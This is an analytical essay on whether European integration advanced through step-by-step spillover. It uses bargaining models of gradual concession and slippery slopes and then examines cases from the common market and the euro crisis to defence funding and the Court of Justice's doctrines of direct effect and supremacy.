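Both states in the model have full information and look ahead, so state 2 foresees the whole process. This foresight makes it resist harder. If land had no effect on military strength, state 2 would give up a tenth of the territory at once and then nothing more. Because land does affect strength, it gives up only a hundredth at a time, but the concessions continue. With *δ* at 0.95, each concession would be a quarter as large, and the process would take 200 rounds to finish.

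Concessions snowball only if each one transfers enough power. If ten extra percentage points of territory improve a state's chance of winning by only five points, Fearon's formula gives a stable division of 70 to 30 with the same costs. If they improve it by twenty points, the concessions grow, and the outcome depends on state 1's initial share. If state 1 begins with more than 40 per cent, state 2 disappears. If it begins with less, state 1 has to give up land, even though it makes all the offers, and shrinks to about 10 per cent.

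Large jumps in power can instead lead to war. If giving up one strip of land, such as the far bank of a river, would leave state 2 almost defenceless, it may prefer war to any concession. Both sides would do better if state 1 could promise not to use its new advantage, but nothing would hold it to that promise. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars and in attacks meant to gain the advantage of striking first. The stronger side could sometimes reassure the weaker one by giving up another source of strength, for instance by withdrawing troops from the border.

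Fearon suggests that the problem may also arise when firms bargain over market shares or parties over electoral rules. He doesn't discuss integration, but the parallel is clear if we substitute leaving for war and control over tasks for land. If each task a member hands over makes leaving slightly harder, a central body that wanted more power would do best to ask for it in small amounts, and members would resist only the requests that obviously shifted the balance.

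But State 2 can refuse only by going to war, whereas members of an organisation that decides by unanimity can vote no. Fearon conjectures that where both sides must agree to any change, a division will last as long as neither side would rather fight than live with it. A veto is therefore a safeguard, but it can only preserve the existing arrangement. In the customs example every member had a veto, and using it would have left them with 97 and later 94.

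### Refusing a good first step

If people can see where a series of steps leads and are free to stay out, they may refuse to take the first one. In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012) analyse decisions that change who will hold power later. They find that people may resist changes that would make a society more efficient, because of the further changes that would follow.

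Suppose a king values absolute rule at 100, a constitutional monarchy at 104 and a democracy at 96. The merchants would also gain from a constitution, because it would make their property safer. But once they had a parliament they would use it to introduce democracy, so the king refuses the constitution. Both sides miss out on a change they would have welcomed if it could have lasted. Acemoglu and colleagues state the general principle that an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives that powerful groups prefer are unstable.

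The governments that kept trade in services out of the Community's control in 1997, because they feared what the Commission would do next, behaved rather like the king. They avoided a step they might have regretted but also lost whatever benefit it would have brought, so the fear of a harmful chain of steps can do damage even if the chain never starts.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh calls this loss the "slippery slope inefficiency". In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003), he suggests guaranteeing in advance that the feared step will not follow. For example, a constitutional right to own guns could make some gun owners more willing to accept registration, because they would worry less about it leading to confiscation. The guarantee works only as far as people trust the courts to enforce it.

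### What else can push a chain along

Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will bring about one you oppose. Those others may have the deciding votes the second time, so a society sensible enough to take the first step will not necessarily be sensible enough to stop there, as a common objection to slippery slope arguments assumes it will.

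The moderates can often stop at the middle position. Suppose 30 per cent of voters want no police cameras on the streets, 40 per cent want cameras that keep no permanent record, and 30 per cent want cameras with face recognition and archives. The moderates can join one side to install the cameras and the other side to block face recognition. But installing the cameras can lead to face recognition if some voters like the middle position least.

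In Volokh's example of such a slope, 42 per cent want full surveillance and 14 per cent want only the basic cameras. Another 18 per cent think cameras are a waste of money, but would want full use of them once the money was spent. The remaining 26 per cent want as little surveillance as possible. Any change needs 55 per cent of the vote. A proposal for full surveillance gets 42 per cent and fails, while a proposal for basic cameras gets 56 per cent and passes. Once the cameras are paid for, a proposal to add face recognition passes with 60 per cent, because the 18 per cent who opposed the cameras now want full use of them. The people who wanted only the basic cameras made their least favourite outcome possible by voting for them, and there is no majority for taking the cameras down.

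Here 42 per cent wanted the final result all along, so it is not a result that nobody wanted. Most of the slopes that Volokh describes also favour a committed group over people who would have preferred to stop earlier. That may be enough to justify the worry about central power, but it is a different complaint from the one in the customs example, where every member lost.

A first step can also change the balance of political power. A new agency has employees and beneficiaries who want it to grow, which is close to what Haas and Lindberg assumed about the Community's officials. The balance can shift even if nobody changes their opinion. Suppose half of the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, while the other half favour it by 75 to 25. The ban fails, with 52.5 per cent against. If compulsory safety classes then discourage new buyers until only 40 per cent of voters own guns,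 opposition falls to 47 per cent and the ban can pass. Integration could similarly increase the number of firms that trade across borders and so want common rules.

Small changes also attract little attention. Voters have limited time, so they tend to leave minor questions to politicians and experts, and journalists are less interested in the sixth or seventh step of a series than in the first. Volokh adds that legislators treat a movement's latest victory as evidence of its strength and become more reluctant to oppose the movement. Reasons can also carry over from one step to the next. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman point out that actions in law and public policy usually need a justification. Anyone who wants joint border police can then use an argument that people have already accepted for joint customs.

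All of this shows what can happen but not how often. Volokh relies mainly on hypothetical examples because, as he admits, it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another or the second would have come anyway. He also notes that a first step can make the next less likely. Gun registration, for example, might energise its opponents, or work so badly that its supporters lose interest in further controls.

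### Conditions for a harmful chain

In all of these models, going back is hard and the halfway point is unstable. In most of them, people also fail to foresee the final result or are unsure what it will be.

| Model | Why going back is hard | Why the halfway point doesn't hold | What full foresight would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs service | Leaving is worth 95, then 90 | The value of membership falls | The country would not join |
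| Three voters | Nobody can propose a return to x | A majority prefers the next option | The voters would stop at y |
| Village shop | The shop has closed | Each purchase elsewhere weakens the shop | Nothing, unless the villagers act together |
| Fearon's two states | War is costly, and state 2 grows weaker | State 1 can always demand a little more | Already assumed: state 2 concedes slowly but still disappears |
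| Volokh's cameras | The money has gone | Some voters like the middle position least | The moderates would vote against cameras |

Easy exit would protect the customs union's members, and an open agenda would protect the three voters. Researchers can also study how hard it is to leave, and Britain's departure from the European Union provides a test. Pierson's account of how European governments lost control relies on both the growing difficulty of leaving and politicians' short time horizons.

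Unstable halfway points are probably less common than the models suggest. Schmitter expects most organisations to end in encapsulation, which is a stable halfway point. If the joint customs service had continued to deliver 104, nobody would have needed a border police force to rescue it.

Foreseeing a bad result protects a party only if it can stop the chain of steps by refusing, or can stay out without losing anything. The country in the customs example could at first have stayed out and kept its 100. But if its neighbours had gone ahead without it, its exporters might have faced new barriers. If those barriers had cut the value of staying out to 94, the country would have joined even knowing it would end up with 96.

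## Did European integration advance by spillover?

The customs example depends on the assumption that each step creates the need for the next. Since Haas's first book, scholars have argued about whether this happened in Europe.

The main rival explanation is liberal intergovernmentalism, which Moravcsik traces to the historian Alan Milward and like-minded political scientists. It explains a major agreement in three stages. First, changes in the world economy alter what a country's producers want, and their government adopts those demands. Governments then bargain, and those that need a deal least get most of what they want. Finally, they hand some powers to common institutions so that each can trust the others to keep their promises.

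Both theories predict that companies will lobby and governments will sign treaties, so neither fact helps us choose between them. We can test each case by asking whether governments would have faced much the same problem without the earlier step.

### From coal and steel to a common market

Haas presented the European Economic Community of 1957 as spillover from the Coal and Steel Community. If he was right, integration should have spread first to the sectors most closely tied to coal and steel, and advocates of the Coal and Steel Community should have promoted the Economic Community.

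Milward and Moravcsik point instead to a change in trade. Before the war, industrial countries mainly traded manufactured goods for raw materials from poorer countries. Afterwards, they increasingly sold manufactured goods to one another, often the same kinds of goods, as when France and Germany sell each other cars. Governments whose exporters stood to gain would have wanted lower tariffs on goods in general, with or without a coal and steel authority.

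The choice of sectors favours the rival theory, since the customs union succeeded while the plans for transport and atomic energy stalled. Monnet, who was behind the first step, had expected integration to spread through regulated, technically advanced industries, and he disliked the idea of a general market. According to Moravcsik, Monnet repeatedly begged the Belgian and Dutch foreign ministers, Paul-Henri Spaak and Johan Willem Beyen, and the German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, in 1955 and 1956 to abandon the next step, the customs union.

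The timing supports the same conclusion, since most of the shift in trade happened well before the members had finished removing their tariffs. Haas knew of this explanation but gave it one paragraph, five pages from the end of a 527-page book. He conceded that governments' positions at the Messina conference, where the talks began in 1955, matched their economic incentives, but he attributed their cooperation to a growing sense of "engagement" with one another.

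Niemann and Schmitter still describe the common market as spillover from coal and steel. They add that the members completed the customs union ahead of schedule and made progress on a common farm policy, but both theories can explain those successes. A weaker version of Haas's claim may survive, because the same six governments had already built a council and a court together, which probably made a wider treaty easier to negotiate. Moravcsik is defending his own theory, and his evidence doesn't rule out that kind of help, but it does make it hard to believe that problems in coal and steel drove governments into a common market. The new Community also had a much wider scope but weaker central institutions, so the second step did not simply add to the power of the first centre.

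The farm policy is a popular example of a step whose results nobody intended. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf argued that it trapped governments in overproduction and high subsidies. Moravcsik replies that ministers knew what would happen. Experts had recommended lower subsidies, and politicians, particularly in Germany, rejected the advice because it would have lost them support. If so, the founders chose the policy knowingly, although later governments inherited it and could not easily change it.

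### The single market and the Delors Commission

The member states had abolished tariffs on one another's goods well before the 1980s, but differing national rules still kept many products out. In the Single European Act of 1986, they agreed to remove these barriers by 1993. Kollárik (2026), in *European Financial Governance after the Global Crisis*, treats the agreement as a response to functional pressure, because governments could not get the full benefit of the customs union while the other barriers and slow decision-making remained.

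That is close to Lindberg's definition of spillover. Liberal intergovernmentalists attribute the same agreement to growing foreign investment and conflicting national regulations, which were affecting companies in much of the world. The two explanations are partly compatible. Companies everywhere disliked conflicting regulations, but those regulations mattered more to European exporters once tariffs no longer limited their trade.

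The single market is also the best case for cultivated spillover. Jacques Delors, who became president of the Commission in 1985, campaigned hard for the single market. Moravcsik argues that an official like Delors can be decisive only if he has an advantage that governments lack, such as better information or a reputation as an honest mediator. He thinks these advantages are rare, because governments have large staffs and strong reasons to prepare for negotiations.

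Moravcsik nevertheless accepts that parts of the single market programme went beyond what governments could and would have achieved by themselves. He calls it nearly the only verified case in which the Commission or the Parliament decisively affected a major bargain, and says that even this effect was limited. His concession is significant because he is the theory's leading critic, but one partial success in half a century suggests that the Commission seldom drove the largest steps. He makes a separate exception for the Court of Justice, whose rulings extended European law in ways governments had not intended.

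The next step was from the single market to a common currency. Kollárik reports Tranholm-Mikkelsen's argument that free movement of capital would make exchange rates more volatile and so raise the cost of trade within the market, a cost that a single currency would remove. But European monetary cooperation began to develop after President Nixon took the dollar off the gold standard in 1971, long before the single market, so the market may have strengthened the case for the euro but did not start the search for stable exchange rates.

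### Open borders, visas and asylum

Niemann and Schmitter treat the link between open borders and common visa and asylum policies as strong functional pressure, even if officials exaggerated it. Governments cared about free movement partly because citizens would notice it more than any other benefit of the single market. Once a visitor admitted by Portugal could travel freely to Denmark, the Danish government had an interest in Portugal's visa policy. It also had an interest in other countries' asylum rules, because an applicant rejected by one country might move to another and apply again.

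If functional spillover was at work, opening borders should have led to common policies on entry, and it did. Liberal intergovernmentalists would expect governments to coordinate only as much as they needed to and keep control of the rest, which also happened. Moravcsik described the results in 2005 as mostly exchanges of data, loose common standards and coordination between national administrations. Governments still decided individual cases and chose how many immigrants to admit.

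The functional link therefore explains why governments began cooperating on a new subject much better than it explains how much authority they gave up. In Schmitter's terms, the result was closer to spill-around than to spillover. It also left the border-free Schengen zone with an obvious weakness, because the countries on its outer edge had to guard the common border and, under the Dublin rules, handle most asylum claims from people who arrived there.

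### Failing forward: from the euro to a banking union

The euro was also incomplete, because its members shared a currency and a central bank but each kept its own budget and supervised its own banks. Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2016), in *Failing Forward?*, argue that such gaps come from the way governments bargain. Governments want different things, so they agree only on what the least willing will accept. When the incomplete institution runs into a crisis, they must dismantle it or add to it. They add to it, but again only as much as all of them will accept, so another gap remains and the cycle can repeat.

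This argument combines the two rival theories. Each agreement is a hard bargain of the kind Moravcsik describes, but the sequence of agreements resembles spillover.

The gap that mattered most in the euro crisis left banks and their governments exposed to each other's losses. Suppose a bank can lose €10 billion before it fails, and it holds €60 billion of its own government's bonds. The government borrows heavily to rescue a different bank. Investors begin to doubt that the government will repay, and its bonds lose a fifth of their value. The first bank has now lost €12 billion, so it fails, and the government has to borrow again.

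The first repairs were small. In 2010, governments set up a system to coordinate their national supervisors, which left the link between banks and governments in place. In December 2011, the European Central Bank offered banks cheap long-term loans. Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2021) point out in *Failing forward?* that the loans seemed to calm the markets for Spanish and Italian debt, but also tied banks and governments more closely together and led to another crisis the following summer.

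Governments agreed only then to put the central bank in charge of supervising the largest banks. They later added a common procedure for closing failed banks and a fund that the banks would build up over eight years from 2016. The Commission proposed common deposit insurance in 2015, but Kollárik reports that political resistance has kept governments from adopting it. Savers in a weak country therefore still depend largely on a national scheme, and part of the original link survives.

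Banking union fits Niemann's test for functional spillover well. Governments' original goal, keeping the currency, was important, and they could not secure it while they and the banks were weakening each other. Small remedies had failed. Business associations and research institutes were also calling for European solutions, as we would expect from political spillover.

The trigger, however, was a financial crisis in the United States. Kollárik answers that an outside shock can become an internal cause when it exposes weaknesses in what governments have built. That is reasonable here, because the euro had made the shock harder to manage, for example by preventing a member in trouble from devaluing its currency. But by the same reasoning, almost any outside event could count as evidence for neofunctionalism, unless we also require that the earlier step of integration made the damage worse.

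The banking case also differs from Haas's account of integration by miscalculation. Jones and colleagues note that many leaders knew their temporary repairs would not last but adopted them anyway because they could not agree on anything better. Better forecasts would not have prevented this kind of chain, since these leaders already foresaw the problem.

This piecemeal approach did severe harm. Jones and colleagues call its failures "catastrophic for the citizens of many crisis-plagued member states". The pattern resembles the customs example, in which each repair only has to improve on a position that has already got worse. Nobody can observe how the members would have fared in the financial crisis with separate currencies, so this harm doesn't prove that they would have done better without the euro.

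In their later article, Jones and colleagues say that failing forward is one pattern among several. They expect it when a crisis is serious, European institutions already have some power in the field, and the existing arrangement would be hard to dismantle. A serious crisis usually affects many members, is unfamiliar and threatens the arrangement's survival. These conditions improve on the basic argument, which risks treating every reform as proof that the previous arrangement was incomplete. A researcher can estimate how hard an arrangement would be to dismantle before knowing what governments will do.

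### Why the euro crisis and the Schengen crisis ended differently

Schimmelfennig's comparison of the euro and migration crises in *European Integration (Theory) in Times of Crisis* comes closest to a controlled test of the theories. Schimmelfennig traces both crises to outside shocks. The American financial crisis hit the euro area, and wars in Syria, Iraq and Afghanistan helped to double the number of people seeking asylum in the EU to nearly 1.3 million in 2015. Both shocks hit an incomplete system and started a fight over who should bear the burden. They also dominated national politics and helped parties opposed to the EU.

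The two crises had very different outcomes. During the euro crisis, no country left the currency, and governments created a permanent rescue fund, closer supervision of national budgets and the banking union. During the Schengen crisis, Germany, Austria, France, Sweden and others brought back checks at some internal borders and kept extending them. Governments agreed to move up to 160,000 refugees from the most affected countries to others, but had moved only an eighth of the planned number by June 2017, and they rejected a permanent quota system.

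In Schimmelfennig's reading, liberal intergovernmentalism implies little new integration in either crisis, because the countries that suffered least wanted something close to the existing rules and would lose from any transfer of money or people. Postfunctionalism, which emphasises public opposition, also suggests similar results in the two crises, because both were intensely political. He argues that neofunctionalism does better because it takes into account how damaging earlier integration had made it to go back.

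The cost of reversing integration was far higher for the euro than for Schengen. In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS estimated that leaving the euro would cost a weak member 40 to 50 per cent of its annual output in the first year, and a strong member such as Germany 20 to 25 per cent. The most pessimistic study of a collapse of Schengen put the loss at 0.2 per cent of output a year. The UBS figures are guesses about an event that has never happened, but even the lowest is a hundred times the Schengen estimate.

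High exit costs changed the bargaining among euro governments. Each wanted the others to pay but preferred paying to letting a member default, so they fought over the bill and then paid it whenever a default was close. Governments in the Schengen crisis faced no such danger. Countries away from the main migration routes did best by refusing to take refugees, whatever anyone else did. Even small states on the routes could protect themselves by closing a border or helping migrants cross to the next country.

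The central institutions differed too, since the European Central Bank could act with its own money and authority while the EU's border and asylum agencies could do little without national governments.

Governments did compare two costs and choose the lower one, as a liberal intergovernmentalist might reply, but adopting the euro had created much of the danger that made the later steps necessary. After the euro began, investors treated southern members as safe, and large sums flowed there from the north. If France and Germany had refused to rescue the southern governments, they would have had to rescue their own banks. This is the clearest real example of membership making a fallback worse.

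With only two cases, other differences may have mattered. A government can lend money and hope to get it back, whereas accepting refugees may change a country permanently. The political scientists Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse think the crises became political in different ways. Jachtenfuchs and Genschel (2018), in *From market integration to core state powers*, put more weight on what the crises had in common. They argue that both touched powers that governments regard as central to a state, such as taxation and border control, so sharing risks and burdens centrally was not feasible. Their argument fits taxes and deposit insurance, which stayed national, but the transfer of bank supervision has no equivalent in asylum policy.

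The contrast lasted for years. *Cascading opt-outs?* (Schimmelfennig, 2023) found that members still could not agree on a thorough reform of the asylum system. In 2024 they adopted a package of asylum laws that lets a country help the most affected members with money instead of taking people in. Low exit costs had delayed a common response but did not prevent one.

### Health, digital platforms and defence

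The coronavirus pandemic pushed European governments into another new field, health policy. EU treaties leave the organisation of health care to the members, and in March 2020 governments closed borders, restricted exports and seized shipments of medical equipment. *EU health policy in the aftermath of COVID-19*, an analysis of five initiatives that followed, attributes their quick turn to joint action largely to their dependence on one another, which the common market had deepened. Italy, for instance, made medical products that other countries needed, so cutting it off harmed everyone.

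The new powers were modest. Members gave the EU's health programme €5.1 billion, more than ten times its previous budget, and strengthened the agencies for medicines and disease control. The disease agency would make non-binding recommendations on governments' emergency plans. Most of the changes were what Schmitter calls build-up, in which existing bodies gain authority over tasks they already have. The Commission had prepared some of the ideas years before, including a larger role in emergency planning that governments had rejected after the 2009 swine flu outbreak.

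This is moderate support for neofunctionalism. The analysis counts spillover, spill-around and build-up as equally consistent with the theory, which makes the prediction easy to satisfy. But governments had tried acting alone and quickly found that it had serious drawbacks, which is the kind of evidence needed to support the theory.

*Digital Policy as a Driver of Integration* (Heidebrecht, 2025) compares the EU's 2022 laws on online platforms with its pandemic recovery fund, both of which strengthened the Commission. Spillover explains the platform laws better than it explains the fund. Large platforms operate across the single market, and national authorities had struggled to enforce the EU's earlier privacy law against them. Germany and France tried national rules for online content before coming to favour European ones, while Ireland, where several technology companies have their European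 headquarters, was more sceptical. The Commission can now fine the largest firms up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking the competition rules, and up to 20 per cent for repeated offences.

The recovery fund, worth about €670 billion at 2018 prices, came mainly from a bargain between governments. Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden wanted more loans, fewer grants and strict conditions. The breakthrough came when Germany joined France in supporting grants funded by joint borrowing. Members had never borrowed together on this scale, so the fund was one of the largest recent steps in integration, yet it owed relatively little to spillover. Heidebrecht found spillover in platform regulation, but chose that case partly because spillover was likely there, so the result is weaker evidence that integration generally advances this way.

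Defence is a harder test, since EU treaties give the Commission no powers over it and rule out legislation on it. Yet the Commission has run an €8 billion fund for defence research and development since 2021, and in 2025 members agreed to €150 billion in joint loans for buying weapons. *Isomorphic Spillover and Its Limits* (Bora, 2026) shows that the legal basis for the fund was the EU's existing power over research and industrial competitiveness, and for the loans its power over economic and monetary policy.

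This case is relevant to worries about gradual centralisation because the EU used powers that governments had granted for one purpose to enter a field they had reserved for themselves. But Bora thinks the main push came from outside, through Russian aggression and a wish to match what powerful states such as the United States do. He calls the process "isomorphic spillover", meaning that the EU takes on new tasks as it comes to resemble a state. The name is a little misleading, because Haas used "spillover" for pressure that came from earlier integration, which in this case provided the powers more than the motive.

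The same method also limited what the Commission could do. Governments still decide what threats they face and which weapons they need, and they must approve the fund's annual programme. By one European Parliament estimate, the fund spends €40 million to €90 million on high-risk research, at most a fortieth of what the American military research agency DARPA spends.

Hansen (2026), in *EU Integration After the Liberal International Order*, also gives priority to outside pressure. He compares EU strategy documents from 2003, 2016 and 2022 and finds a shift from the language of trade and law towards that of sovereignty and security. Such documents are better evidence of how leaders justify integration than of why they agree to it, but the shift fits Bora's account.

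### Moravcsik's forecast of a stable settlement

Moravcsik argued in 2005 that the EU had reached a plateau. It might admit more members and adjust its policies, but he expected neither spillover nor outside shocks to upset the basic division of power in the medium term. Delors had forecast in 1988 that 80 per cent of economic legislation would come from the EU within ten years. Moravcsik cited studies that put the EU's share of national rule-making at only 10 to 20 per cent.

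He based the forecast on the EU's limited power. It had no army or police, accounted for about 2 per cent of public spending in Europe, and employed fewer than 30,000 people. National officials carried out most of its rules. Fundamental change needed unanimous consent, and he saw little functional pressure for it.

Much of this has held up. The EU still has no army and no general power to tax, and national governments still run schools, pensions and health care. Even the defence loans leave military planning to them. Moravcsik also named budget coordination among euro countries as an area where significant spillover might still occur.

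But Moravcsik underestimated how much could change without a new constitution. The euro crisis began within five years and led to central supervision of banks and much closer control of national budgets. The EU has since borrowed hundreds of billions of euros for its members, although he had said it was "condemned in perpetuity" to regulate with little freedom to spend. The need for unanimous consent was a weaker barrier than he expected, because a severe crisis can make every government agree.

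The failed part of the forecast does not clearly support neofunctionalism. The pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine were outside shocks, and liberal intergovernmentalism does not depend on governments foreseeing every crisis. The euro crisis is the only case in which an earlier step of integration clearly turned an outside shock into a threat that governments could not escape on their own.

Several steps in European integration therefore did lead to later ones, but they do not form a continuous chain from coal and steel to joint borrowing. Some of the largest steps had mainly outside causes, and some strong functional pressures produced little central authority. Spillover centralised power most when earlier integration was very hard to reverse.

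| Step | Source of the pressure | Gain in central authority | Evidence for spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and steel to the common market, 1957 | Mostly changes in trade | Much wider scope, weaker institutions | Weak |
| Common market to single market, 1986 | Remaining trade barriers, plus growing foreign investment | Substantial, with help from the Delors Commission | Moderate |
| Single market to the euro, 1992 | Unstable exchange rates, a problem since the 1970s | Very large in monetary policy | Mixed |
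| Free movement to visas and asylum | The opening of internal borders | Small at first | Strong for cooperation, weak for central control |
| Euro to banking union, from 2012 | An outside shock that the euro had made worse | Large, but without common deposit insurance | Strong |
| Schengen crisis, 2015 to 2017 | An outside shock to an incomplete system | Small | Pressure existed but was too weak |
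| Health policy, from 2020 | The pandemic, plus dependence on shared supplies | Modest, mostly for existing agencies | Moderate |
| Recovery fund, 2020 | The pandemic and bargaining between governments | Large joint borrowing, intended as temporary | Weak |
| Platform laws, 2022 | Companies operating across the single market | Large powers to investigate and fine | Fairly strong, in an easy case |
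| Defence industry, from 2021 | Mostly outside threats and imitation of other states | Money and rules, but no military planning | Weak for the motive, strong for the means |

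## Did authority escape the governments that delegated it?

European governments wrote the Union's treaties, appointed its judges and central bankers, and kept the right to change the rules. Whether they lost control depends on whether they could use that right when an institution did something they disliked.

Social scientists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent who has more time or skill, or whom others trust to be impartial. The agent has its own aims and knows more about the work than the principal, so the principal must either pay for close supervision or accept some drift from what it wanted. A homeowner who thinks a builder is overcharging can sack the builder. European governments are in a weaker position, because they can change the treaties only if all of them agree.

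Suppose six governments rate trade rules from 0, where each country protects its firms as it likes, to 10, where no country may protect anything. Their favourite ratings are 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and each prefers rules closer to its favourite. They sign a treaty they all read as a 4, and a court then rules that it means 7. Five of the six would rather have 4, but amending the treaty requires all six to agree and the government that likes 8 refuses, so 7 stands. If the court had ruled 9, all six would have preferred 8 and could have agreed to overrule it. The governments can still stop a ruling that all of them oppose, but the court can move far from the deal they thought they had made.

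Sandholtz and Stone Sweet call the Court of Justice a trustee rather than an ordinary agent because it can give orders to the governments that created it, and they have almost no chance of reversing its decisions. The unanimity rule that governments insisted on to protect themselves from the centre also makes it hard for them to overrule the Court.

### How control slips over time

Pierson's *The Path to European Integration* (1994; final version 1996) gives the best-known account of how governments lose control. He accepts that governments dominate each big treaty negotiation and pursue their own interests, but he argues that they negotiate within limits that earlier governments created, often unintentionally.

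One reason is that politicians care more about the next election than the distant future. Pierson quotes Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, who refused to spend political capital on what would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Ministers also cannot follow the details of every subject the Union handles. After 1986, committees of specialists drew up workplace safety rules by combining the best practice of several countries, and the results were often stricter than any member's existing law. The southern members had the most to lose from strict rules but had too few specialists to keep up with the work.

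Governments also change their minds, or lose office to people who disagree with them. A new government inherits all existing European law. It may be able to opt out of a new treaty, but it cannot discard what its predecessors accepted. Companies and workers have also made plans that rely on the rules, which makes those rules harder to change.

Equal pay is an example of all this. The 1957 treaty required equal pay for men and women, but governments included the article as a face-saving concession to France and did not expect it to matter. In the 1970s they wanted an easy response to the women's movement, so they passed several directives on equal treatment without much idea of their legal force. In 1976 the Court ruled that Gabrielle Defrenne, a Belgian air hostess, could rely on the equal pay article against her former employer. The more conservative governments that came to power after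 1980 were reluctant to pass new directives, but the Court kept applying the old ones. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet report that when France and Britain vetoed proposals on pregnancy and occupational pensions, the Court put the core of those proposals into effect by interpreting existing law.

Governments did limit one of these rulings. In the *Barber* case of 1990, the Court extended equal treatment to occupational pensions. Pierson cites estimates that applying the ruling to past years could cost up to £40 billion in Britain and 35 billion marks in Germany. After intense lobbying, the governments unanimously added a protocol to the 1992 Maastricht Treaty that restricted claims for earlier years. Like the ruling of 9 in the example, *Barber* went too far for every government.

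The political scientist Lisa Martin argues that governments may still be in control when they do not intervene, because an agent who expects punishment for going too far may stay within bounds. Governments don't need to watch constantly either, because interest groups will complain when something goes wrong. Pierson replies that complaints are of little use if governments cannot act on them. They would need unanimity to curb the Court, and might damage the single market by doing so. His reply is convincing for powers that the treaties already grant, but weaker for new ones, where governments can learn from experience and write tighter rules.

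Control can also shift away from the centre. Pierson points out that Canada's founders wanted a highly centralised federation and left the provinces some tasks that seemed trivial at the time. Those tasks became very important as governments took on more social and economic policy, and Canada is now less centralised than the United States.

### The joint-decision trap

A government can also lose control of a policy without a court or commission taking it over. Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, found this problem in West Germany, where the federal government needed the regional governments' consent for joint policies, and in the European Community.

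Governments that fail to agree on a new joint policy can each act alone, but once they have adopted one, it stays in force unless they agree to change it. Suppose three members adopt a farm subsidy that benefits them all, and prices then change so that one member gains 2 from it while the others each lose 3. The two losing members would veto the subsidy if it were new, but the third can veto its abolition. The members may also be unable to deal with the problem separately, because a common policy often bars them from having their own.

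In principle the two losers could pay the winner 3 to give up the subsidy, and everyone would be better off. Scharpf argues that such deals fail because governments cannot easily put a price on a loss of autonomy and may not know in advance who will lose or by how much. Governments that distrust the way costs are shared also use their vetoes to bargain for a better share. In 1984 they agreed on only temporary repairs, and only under the threat of British withdrawal and the approaching bankruptcy of the farm policy.

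The joint-decision trap also limits central power. Scharpf found that governments would rather accept a policy they disliked than give up their veto over the next one. He summed up the Community's record as "frustration without disintegration and resilience without progress". Each government had lost some control, but the central institutions had not gained it. Under step-by-step integration, then, members can lose the power to reverse a decision even if no single centre accumulates authority.

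Scharpf was too pessimistic about whether governments could escape deadlock. He doubted that the wider use of majority voting, agreed in 1986, would make much difference, but governments went on to pass much of the single market programme by majority vote. In 1992 they also cut the guaranteed prices that were central to the farm policy and compensated farmers with direct payments.

### How the Court made the treaties binding

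The Court of Justice went further beyond what governments had expected than any other institution. The 1957 treaty let national judges ask the Court what European law meant, but left it mainly to the Commission and other governments to act against a government that broke the rules.

In 1960 the Dutch transport company Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged 8 per cent duty instead of the previous 3. The company objected that the treaty forbade members to raise duties on one another's goods. The Belgian, Dutch and West German governments argued against letting a private company rely on that ban. The Court ruled for the company in 1963. Under the resulting doctrine of direct effect, people can rely on a sufficiently clear rule of European law in their own national courts.

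In *The Transformation of Europe*, the legal scholar Weiler explains why this mattered. When a state breaks an ordinary treaty, it is usually up to another state to complain, and that state may prefer to keep quiet for diplomatic reasons. But a government that broke European law now faced lawsuits from its own citizens and companies, who had no such reason to hold back.

A national parliament could still have avoided its treaty obligations by passing a new law that contradicted them. The Court of Justice ruled this out in 1964. The case arose when Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer and shareholder in an electricity company that Italy had nationalised, refused to pay a 1,925-lire bill from ENEL, the new state supplier. Italy's Constitutional Court had ruled a few months earlier that a later Italian law overrode the treaty. The Court of Justice held that European law took precedence, although no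 article of the treaty contained this rule. By Weiler's account, even a minor Commission regulation now outranked an act of a national parliament.

Weiler calls the result the closure of "selective exit", the practice of staying in the Community while ignoring inconvenient obligations. The Court closed off this option without any change to the treaty. Governments could still leave altogether, but that was a far more drastic step.

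The Court of Justice had no police to enforce its rulings, so it depended on national judges. Once a Dutch or Italian judge had asked for a ruling and applied it, the government could defy the Court only by defying its own courts. Many lower judges also benefited, because they could now set aside national laws they had previously had to apply. Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli argued in 1993 that litigants, lawyers and judges advanced integration by pursuing their own interests, much as Haas had expected of companies and trade unions. They added that technical legal language hid the rulings' political importance, and that respect for the law made it awkward for politicians to attack them.

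The highest national courts took longer to persuade. Judges in Germany and Italy were reluctant to put European law above their own constitutions when the treaty had no bill of rights. In 1969 the Court of Justice began to check European measures against fundamental rights, which Weiler considers critical to its acceptance. France's highest administrative court held out until 1989, 25 years after the *Costa* judgment.

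Governments could have overturned these doctrines by amending the treaty, but they never did, partly because an amendment required unanimity. The early cases also involved small sums, and each government benefited when the others had to keep their promises. Weiler adds an explanation that uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, or leaving an organisation, and voice, or trying to change it from within. People who find it harder to leave tend to demand more say. After the crisis of 1965 and 1966, governments in practice kept a veto over new laws that affected their vital interests. They could tolerate strict enforcement because they controlled what the Court would enforce. Lawyers at the time thought the Community was turning into a federation, while political scientists thought national governments were taking it back, and each group was right about the part it studied.

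### Competence creep

Binding rules threaten governments less if they apply only to subjects that the governments agreed to share. The Jean Monnet Program's *Teaching Material* begins with Article 5 of the European Community treaty, which contained three principles meant to limit such rules. The Community could act only where the treaty gave it power, only where members could not achieve the aim well enough themselves, and only as far as necessary.

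Broad clauses elsewhere in the treaties weakened those limits by allowing competence creep, the gradual widening of powers without a new treaty. One clause let governments act unanimously where the treaty gave no specific power but action was necessary to achieve one of the Community's aims. They used it in 1979 to protect wild birds, seven years before they gave the Community an explicit power over the environment. Since every government had to agree, the governments kept control of this kind of creep, but ministers could use it to give the Community new powers without asking their parliaments to ratify a treaty.

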